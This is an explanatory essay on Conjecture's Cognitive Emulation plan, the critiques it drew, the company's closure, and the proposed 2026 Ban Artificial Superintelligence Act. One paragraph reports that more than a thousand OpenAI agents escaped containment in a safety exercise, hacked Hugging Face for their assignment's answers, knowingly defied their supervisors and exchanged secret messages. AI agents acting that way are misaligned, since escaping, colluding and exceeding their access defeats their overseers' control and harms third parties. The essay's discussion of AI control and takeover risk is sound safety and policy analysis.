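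Conjecture used "emulation" to mean that each step of reasoning did what the corresponding human thought would do, with no hidden side effects. This did not involve copying a brain, and a step could run on either a neural network or ordinary code. The proposal compares this approach to the programming language Rust, which by default protects programmers from certain memory errors. Programmers who need to work without that protection must mark the passage with the word `unsafe`, so readers always know where the danger is.

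Conjecture wanted to mark "Magic" in the same way. This was its term for computation that works without anyone understanding how, which includes most of modern machine learning. Conjecture accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but asked developers to use as little as possible and to keep track of where they used it and why.

Conjecture wanted to imitate people because societies know from experience roughly what people can do and have built laws and institutions around them. It did not claim that people are safe by nature. Its test was whether cognitive emulations could replace the people in an organisation without changing much about how the organisation behaves. It also expected such systems to accept new goals fairly easily, as employees do, and thought that emotions and desires could mostly be left out. Researchers would then use the systems to speed up work on alignment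 before anyone built something more powerful. Conjecture admitted that this was a slower path to AGI.

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) is somewhat more concrete. Under its plan, developers would train LLMs for specific, predictable tasks and use them sparingly. A person would supervise a system that assembles a module for each job. The plan rules out autonomous agents and large opaque models. Tactics.dev kept the modules and the supervision but dropped one of the main restrictions by running on general-purpose models such as Llama 3.

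The 2024 roadmap kept the central claim that AI should reason as people do, so that people can audit it and existing institutions can absorb it. As an example of human reasoning to emulate, it gave "proof techniques", tricks for finding proofs that mathematicians pass on mostly by word of mouth. Conjecture wanted to write such intuitions down precisely enough for software to reuse them, and called this a major milestone. Its examples include greedoids, structures that help to prove when an algorithm that always takes the best-looking next step will reach the best overall result. Mathematicians have already studied these techniques in great detail, but they still learn from one another when to try each one, and the roadmap does not explain how to extract that knowledge.

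The other addition is teaching. Unlike a book, a good teacher can adapt to the student, and learns from doing so. Conjecture imagined experts building a system through long exchanges with it and understanding their own subject better as a result. It gave no design for this either. Conjecture said it had "a lot to say" about what human cognition is and how to achieve it, but "that will have to wait for another day".

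### The objections of 2023

Conjecture had also postponed answers in the earlier debate. Its February proposal withheld nearly all technical detail, on the ground that competitors were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Readers replied that it described a wish more than a research plan. In March 2023 *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, a LessWrong post by three people who had spent several hours on the text, asked what the building blocks were, how to reduce Magic and what would count as an experiment. It also argued that understanding a system today need not reveal what it could learn later, a problem that more detail might not solve. Even someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain, for example, could not tell what it would be able to do at thirty. Conjecture called the questions great and promised a post answering them within a couple of weeks. Someone later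 asked whether it was still coming, and the thread contains no answer.

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, which two anonymous authors posted on the EA Forum that June, called the project "incredibly ambitious" and doubted that it was feasible. Its authors suggested that Conjecture could show the details to a few trusted researchers if publishing them was too dangerous. Conjecture's leaders called the article a "hit piece", declined to answer it point by point, and complained that it did not engage with the company's current direction. The authors replied that there was little public information to engage with. Much of the article concerns Conjecture's management and its chief executive, and some of that rests on confidential complaints that readers cannot check. The critics were right about the lack of public information, though, because outsiders cannot assess a method that Conjecture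 keeps secret.

Leahy explained the secrecy on the podcast Clearer Thinking in June 2023. He said that removing the safety limits from a system like this would often make it stronger, so a published design could show others how to build something dangerous. The argument is consistent, but it also means that Conjecture would have had difficulty publishing evidence for the approach even if it had found any.

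A second objection was that the parts would still be opaque, because people themselves rely heavily on intuition they cannot explain. One reader, an amateur chess player, wrote that most of his ability to see good moves was intuition of this kind, and that AlphaZero, a neural network trained to play chess, seemed to him to play the way he did. If so, a system could be good at chess in the same way people are and still be full of Magic. A footnote in the proposal itself counts a lot of human intuition as Magic.

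Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, made a similar point about scientists, who often follow hunches and justify them afterwards. Leahy largely agreed. He said LLMs could supply the intuition, and that reproducing it in an understandable form might take 50 years. But he argued that intuition makes up less of science than people think. Nobody understands a whole computer, yet at every step of its design someone had to explain something to someone else, in words or blueprints. Leahy wanted AI systems to leave the same kind of record, so that a user who received a program could ask why the system had made any decision and trace the answer to a fact or a logical step.

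The trail would be useful for steps that a reader can check, such as calculations or quotations, but less useful for an LLM's judgments. Leahy pointed out in the same interview that GPT-4 will give a plausible reason for what it did and, when asked again, a completely different one. A model's written reasoning does not always show what led to its answer, and putting the model inside a larger system does not change that.

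The third objection was that human-like reasoning could still be dangerous if it were fast and easy to copy. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation*, another LessWrong post from 2023, asked whether a system that writes in seconds what takes a person hours is still at human level. It also argued that institutions depend on human slowness in ways nobody has noticed. For example, protests against a dictator usually start small and are easy to suppress because people need time to organise. Another reader argued that a single emulation running at human speed is no more useful than an employee, while a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would do a million years of work in a year and be a completely different kind of system.

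Leahy gave up the phrase "no smarter than humans" when Greenberg questioned it, and said instead that the systems would solve problems the way humans do. He expected them to outperform people in some respects, for instance because they never sleep, but he meant to limit them to what John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, could have invented. But a thousand von Neumanns working together without rest could invent a great deal that one could not. Leahy's own account of science supports this, because he argued that much of human thinking takes place in institutions and tools rather than in anyone's head. A large number of fast copies communicating with one another would amount to an institution, so limiting each copy to human methods would not limit what they could do together.

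He openly acknowledged that the limits could easily fail. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* (2023) quotes him as expecting that someone could make such a system superhuman "by just, like, changing variables", which would make it unsafe. On Clearer Thinking he gave the example of a user who puts the system in a loop and tells it to build nanotechnology. Conjecture generally replied that Cognitive Emulation was never meant to prevent misuse. It said that a careful user would be safe, and that it was progress to replace the danger of misaligned AI with the danger of misused AI.

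That would be real progress, but it makes the system's safety depend on whoever runs it. A bounded system's limits have to still hold when a loop is built around it, and such a loop was easy to write on Tactics.dev because other programs could call any tactic.

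## What did the plan depend on, and what became of it?

Conjecture assumes that people will make "the sensible choice" and not go straight for superintelligence, just as they avoid building other catastrophic technologies. This condition appears in the roadmap's conclusion but not in any of its five phases. Conjecture covers it in two sentences and refers readers to a policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, for the details. No software company can meet the condition by itself, and it matters because a readable, bounded system does not stop another company from building one that is neither.

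### Warning, policy and engineering

Leahy and Alfour had published their warning, *The Compendium* (2024), a month earlier, with Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. According to its announcement, it collects the main arguments behind their view of the race to AGI. They describe a race driven by a few companies, with money and computing power from large technology firms. In their account, the leaders of these few companies believe that AGI could bring about a utopia, and each would rather build it than leave it to a rival.

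The five see no barrier that would stop AI at human level. Once AI can do AI research, they expect it to improve faster than people can follow, and they think nobody knows how to give such a system goals that would let humanity survive. In their view, it could be dangerous without hating people if it pursued other goals and was far better than people at achieving them. *The Compendium* asks governments to end the race through national laws and international agreements, and asks readers to talk openly about the danger and press their representatives to act.

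*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti published with three colleagues in October 2024, describes how governments could do this. In the first stage, countries would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would ban AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment it runs in, and unbounded AI, and would use licences to limit how capable general models can become. In the second stage, an international oversight system would keep these rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. Researchers would wait until the third stage to work out how to measure intelligence and how to engineer very powerful AI that stays under human control.

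The roadmap supplies the engineering that the other two texts leave open, but Conjecture started on it about two stages early. It had a good reason to, because a government that bans unbounded AI needs a way to tell which systems are bounded, and developers need an example of what they may still build. Working tactics with proven limits would have met both needs. But Conjecture never published evidence that the limits of its systems would hold, so the roadmap would have given a regulator a definition of bounded AI but no way to test whether a system met it.

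### Would customers pay for safer AI?

Conjecture acknowledged in 2023 that Cognitive Emulation was a slower path to AGI and that others were racing. A company that builds bounded systems has to understand an ability before selling it, while one that trains ever larger general models can sell each new ability as soon as it appears. In the meantime, customers can buy the general model and investors can fund its maker. In *Conjecture*, a post for the company's second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote that it had 20 people, so it could not easily wait for customers who valued caution.

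Leahy and Alfour argued that safe systems would be worth a great deal of money. They wrote that the current economy is built entirely on human cognition, so software that reasons the way people do would fit into institutions already equipped to deal with it, and people could audit it.

However, the economy runs on human cognition because employers have had nothing else to hire. That shows little about what they would choose if they had an alternative. Offices gladly replaced clerks with spreadsheets, which do not add up a column the way a clerk does. Auditing is a better selling point, but its value depends on what a mistake costs the buyer. Suppose a bounded system costs *p*₁ per task and makes errors at a rate *e*₁, while a general agent costs *p*₂ and makes errors at a rate *e*₂. If each error costs the customer *L*, the bounded system is the better buy when

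(*e*₂ − *e*₁) × *L* > *p*₁ − *p*₂.

In an invented example, the bounded system costs 5 dollars per task and fails 1% of the time, while the agent costs 1 dollar and fails 3% of the time. The bounded system is then worth its price only if an error costs the customer more than 200 dollars. A payment to the wrong account can easily cost that much, but a misfiled complaint letter rarely does. So there is a market for auditable AI, but it leaves out much ordinary office work.

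The formula also counts only the customer's own losses. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, that company bears the cost, and the customer has no financial reason to pay for prevention unless the law creates one. The risk of extinction is the extreme case, since it falls on everybody and no buyer is charged for it. The roadmap's two models of good engineering, flight control and nuclear reactors, come from industries in which regulators can forbid the product, so airlines did not have to work out for themselves that certified flight software was worth the money.

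Evidence from 2026 mostly goes against Leahy and Alfour's commercial hopes. Agarwal and colleagues found that open-source projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent worked faster, and that their code became harder to follow. Maintainers of free software are not typical customers, and many may not have noticed the change, but they did not insist on readable code. The tens of thousands of skills in public marketplaces also suggest that developers were building on general agents.

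Mathematics is an even harder case for the roadmap, which made emulating mathematicians' proof techniques a major milestone. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a general model, and people could trust the machine-checked proof whether or not Claude had reasoned like a mathematician.

Other events support the roadmap's view of general agents as products nobody properly controls. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they exchanged tens of thousands of secret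 messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The messages Sanders's office quotes are in plain English. This complicates Conjecture's case, because a readable record is of little use until somebody reads it, and a company in a race is reluctant to take the time.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders cites statements by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that they would voluntarily halt or delay development if their models outran their safeguards, and says that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them by September 2026. The office was promoting a bill at the time, so it was not neutral. But such promises are weak because the first company to stop puts itself at a disadvantage and cannot make the others stop too. By then some of the industry's leaders wanted the government to step in. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names Dario Amodei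 of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among those at odds with President Trump, who had resisted calls for greater oversight.

### The end of Conjecture

Tactics.dev was Conjecture's chance to find out what customers would pay for. In December 2024, Conjecture invited readers of the roadmap to join an alpha test and published its two game tutorials. In August 2026 the roadmap was still the newest article on Conjecture's website, so no article there had announced that Tactics.dev had left the alpha stage or that CTAC had gained the ambitious keywords Leahy and Alfour had planned.

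In March 2026, fifteen months after the roadmap, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, a post on his blog, Expedition to the Far Lands. He also announced that he was becoming US Director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence.

Leahy had already been doing political work alongside the engineering, so this was less of a change of direction than it may look. He had been an adviser to ControlAI, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Later that year he worked with ControlAI to persuade governments to impose a pause on AGI. He continued the political work after the engineering ended.

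The closure is also weak evidence about whether the engineering would have worked. At the time of the roadmap, Conjecture had released little beyond the first two phases, so outsiders had not been able to try most of the plan.

Alfour's writing has shifted in the same way. In a later post on the Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, Alfour explains ControlAI's mission and refers to the organisation as "we". ControlAI seeks an international ban on developing superintelligence by informing government decision-makers. In the United States, it describes its work as strictly non-partisan and says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages asking their elected officials to support such a ban.

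### Leahy's case against "safe" superintelligence

In a later post, *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, Leahy replied to people who accept that superintelligence would be dangerous but propose to build a safe version of it. He thinks almost all such proposals are unworkable and that even trying is immoral, but for the sake of argument he assumes that someone has a research plan that would produce a superintelligence under human control.

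Even then, he argues, the plan is too dangerous to carry out. Nobody can build a controlled superintelligence without learning much about how intelligence works. An uncontrolled one requires much of the same knowledge and is far easier to build, so the researchers will know how to make the dangerous version well before they can make the safe one. From then on, they depend on nobody making a mistake, leaving with the secret or publishing too much. Leahy says he knows of no one with such a plan who has an answer to this. He concludes that a global ban with powerful enforcement has to come first.

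Leahy asserts, but does not demonstrate, that the safe and unsafe versions lie on the same technical path. A system made of small, checked programs might teach its builders less about making an uncontrolled one than a giant neural network would. But Leahy can hardly defend his own project this way, because he conceded in 2023 that a Cognitive Emulation system would often become stronger without its safety limits. The argument in his post therefore applies to the roadmap's last phase. In 2024 he and Alfour had put the condition about superintelligence at the end of their plan, and Leahy now made it the first step.

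Even with a ban, researchers would have to work out how to build safe superintelligence before anyone could build it. One reader of Leahy's post compared this missing knowledge to a textbook. If its instructions were easy enough to follow, people would tend to build the safe kind, and a ban would give researchers time to write the book. Much of the roadmap could be read as a draft of a few early chapters. The reader would have liked to see 30 years of work on aligning systems at the level of Anthropic's Mythos before anyone went further.

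### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most direct attempt to write the roadmap's condition into American law was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September.

The bill would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

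According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would require companies to submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

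The threshold would not affect small-scale research. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, the nearest thing so far to an Empty Language Model, each took less than 1/400 of 10²⁵ operations. But the bill might ban the roadmap's more ambitious ideas. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A Cognitive Emulation that could replace the people in an organisation would meet that definition. Stan gives a narrower definition from the bill text, which requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, so the legality of Phase 5 could depend on the exact wording. A system that learns by writing its own tactics might also count as modifying its own functions.

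The bill would only partly ease the competition problem. A pause on development would not by itself remove existing agents from the market, so a company like Conjecture would still have to compete with them. The charter requirement would apply to sellers as well as builders, so it could keep new foreign systems out of American offices, but it could not stop anyone from building superintelligence abroad. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Under the bill, the new department would work with the State Department towards such agreements. Casar also argued that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

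Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". *The Compendium* describes the same race but does not share Trump's aim of winning it.

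The bill had no number yet when Sanders and Casar unveiled it, and Fortune considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Readers in the LessWrong thread *Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX) introduce* welcomed it, but several doubted that it would pass, and some worried that it would make the issue partisan. Sanders was also thinking of elections, saying "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.
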